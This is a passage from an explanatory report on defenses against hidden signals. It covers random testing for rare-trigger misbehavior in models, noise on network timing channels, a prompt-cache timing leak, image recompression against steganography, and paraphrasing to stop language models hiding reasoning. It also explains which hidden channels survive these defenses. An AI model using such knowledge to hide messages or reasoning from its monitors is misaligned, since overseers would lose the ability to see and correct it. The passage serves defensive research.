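because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A condition with a probability of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of meeting it once, and one with a probability of one in a million takes 3 million. If the behavior appears only in a share q of the cases where the condition holds, seeing it once takes about 3/(pq) trials.

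If 3,000 random trials produce no misbehavior, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below about 0.1%. By the r/p bound, the model could still always misbehave under a trigger present in slightly less than 0.1% of cases.

A developer who chooses the test conditions can make rare combinations common. Suppose the developer lists 20 yes/no conditions, such as whether the prompt is in a certain language or contains a date, and sets each by a coin toss in every trial. Any given three conditions will all hold in one trial out of eight on average. There is a 95% chance that those three will occur together at least once in 23 trials, and at least a 95% chance that all 1,140 possible sets of three will occur in 76 trials. A trigger that requires ten of the conditions needs about 3,070 trials for the same 95% chance. The developer does not have to list the combinations, but must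 recognize the misbehavior when it occurs and then work out which conditions caused it.

Running more trials doesn't help if the test never produces the condition. Random text is a poor substitute for a good list of conditions to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random pair matches a given two-token trigger once in 2.5 billion attempts on average, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 7.5 billion trials.

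### Random delays on packets

Destroying a hidden signal does not require knowing whether there is one, but adding a little noise is seldom enough, because a sender can repeat the message or use an error-correcting code. If noise flips each hidden bit independently with probability f, each transmitted bit still carries

1 − H(f), where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

This is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, about 0.007 bits at 45%, and zero only at 50%. At 45%, sending a 2,048-bit encryption key is still possible in principle, but takes about 280,000 transmitted bits.

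In *NetWarden*, Xing, Kang and Chen built a network switch that adds random delays to suspicious connections. In their tests, a compromised server changed the gaps between packets by 5 to 800 microseconds to leak such a key. Without a defense, the recipient read almost every bit correctly when the changes exceeded 400 microseconds. With the delays, the recipient read about 50% of the bits correctly at every size of change, no better than guessing.

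Delays alone reduced the sending rate of a long transfer by 25%, because senders slow down when the network seems slow. Transfers took 9.8% longer on average and 47.7% longer in the worst case. The full system compensates by confirming receipt of packets early, which makes the network look fast, and by storing copies in case a packet is lost. This reduced the average change in transfer time to 0.06% and the worst-case change to 1.8%.

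However, the switch selects suspicious connections with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which misses the replay channel. To stop that channel, an operator would probably have to delay every connection. The delays would also have to be much longer, since noise of a few microseconds hardly affects a message encoded in gaps of tenths of a second.

In *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, Li and Song (2026) likewise found that existing detectors are unreliable across different kinds of traffic. They trained a program to disturb traffic while another program kept generating new covert channels. For timing channels, the first program reduced the mutual information between message and traffic by an average of 62.1%, with an overhead of 35.7%.

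A timing leak in AI services shows how quickly noise averages out. AI companies save computation by storing intermediate results for recent prompts. A new request that starts with the same text finishes sooner, as do the requests waiting behind it. If customers share this storage, one customer's response times can reveal whether another recently sent a certain text.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measure such a leak by its advantage, the probability of answering "stored" when the text is stored minus the probability of answering "stored" when it is not. Suppose an observer compares the average timing of two groups of k responses, storage shifts the gap between the groups by s, and the company adds independent bell-curve delays with standard deviation σ. Ignoring other noise, the advantage is at least

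2Φ(s√k / (2√2 σ)) − 1

With eight responses in each group, reducing this advantage to 0.1 requires σ to be about 8 times the shift. In measurements on an otherwise idle system, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. An earlier proposal used 20 milliseconds of noise, which left an advantage of over 0.98 for longer texts. Few customers would accept waits of several seconds for a feature meant to save time.

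### Recompressing images

Compressing an image again changes the fine detail where messages are usually hidden, but leaves the visible picture much the same. This can destroy a hidden message even when the hiding scheme is perfectly secure, meaning that no test can detect it. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 hiding methods and 8 detectors, and found that JPEG compression at quality 75, resizing and subsampling (storing part of the image data at lower resolution) cut exact recovery of hidden text to zero.

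The detectors in the comparison were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of images and hiding methods, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Recompression does not depend on recognizing the hiding method, but a sender can prepare for it. Sun and colleagues found that hiding methods trained on simulated platform compression recovered part of their effectiveness. In *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023), messages designed to survive compression were intact in all 60 test images after being uploaded to Facebook, compared with 50 of the 60 for an earlier method.

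*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) proposes a more targeted treatment for every image that enters a company's network. The method adds noise, shifts the image in a direction that should disrupt decoding, and then removes the noise with an ordinary image-generation model. Against Pulsar, which hides messages in newly generated images, it reduced successful decoding to almost zero with little visible change. Frants and Agaian report that simple resizing and recompression either failed against modern hiding methods or reduced image quality too much.

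All these treatments preserve what people can see, so they also preserve any message carried by the visible picture, such as one encoded in the choice of photograph. They can also damage legitimate hidden data, including copyright watermarks.

### Rewriting text

A second language model can reword a text without changing its meaning. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) tested this on several schemes that hid random bits in answers to questions. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, rewrote the answers, and in one version it kept only what was relevant to the question. Under the best conditions, no scheme transmitted more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average. At that rate, a 2,048-bit key would take about 680 kilobytes, the length of a long novel. A better scheme than the ones tested might transmit more.

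Answer quality fell by 8% on a varied set of instructions and only a little on math problems. Rewriting training data can reduce performance even less. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes an experiment with 10,000 correct math solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model trained on rewritten solutions was almost as accurate as one trained on the originals. Rewriting the solutions in separate chunks gave slightly worse results. Deleting words at random is a cruder way to disrupt hidden patterns. In a test on another model, deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more.

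Rewriting cannot remove a message that is part of the meaning. In *Semantic Steganography* (2024), messages hidden in the content of sentences were somewhat robust to paraphrasing, and more than half survived a system that transmits a text's meaning and reconstructs the wording at the other end. In the study by Gisler and colleagues, a teacher's animal preference also passed through faithful paraphrases, although the teacher wrote those paraphrases itself.

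### Shuffling records

The order of 1,000 different records can encode a message of up to log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,530, without changing any record. Shuffling the records, or sorting them by a fixed rule, removes the entire message. This does no harm if the records are independent examples, but it makes the data useless for any purpose that depends on their order, such as forecasting a sensor's next reading.

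Shuffling whole records leaves every relation within a record intact, so a trigger phrase keeps its label. Shuffling each column separately would break that link, but it would also break the link between harmless phrases and their labels, so a model could learn nothing from the result. Scrambling is therefore most useful when the hidden signal and the useful content are in different parts of the data.

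### What the defender must know and control

| Defense | The defender must know | The defender must control | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret features | A family of features that the alteration disturbs | The secrecy of the subset | The adversary keeps the whole family normal or learns the subset |
| Random assignment | Which conditions to try and what misbehavior looks like | The inputs | The condition is not among those tried |
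| Scrambling | Which details users do not need | Every path the data can take | The signal is in what users do need |

Secret features suit a defender who only receives data, such as a newspaper checking photographs from strangers. Random assignment requires more control over the source of the data, such as a developer has over a model. Of these defenses, only random assignment can identify the cause of a behavior, so that the developer can fix it.

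Scrambling requires the least knowledge of the adversary, but it burdens everyone, including people who have nothing to hide. It also doesn't detect attempts to leak information. A company that recompresses every outgoing image may stop an employee from leaking a password through one, but it won't know that the employee tried.
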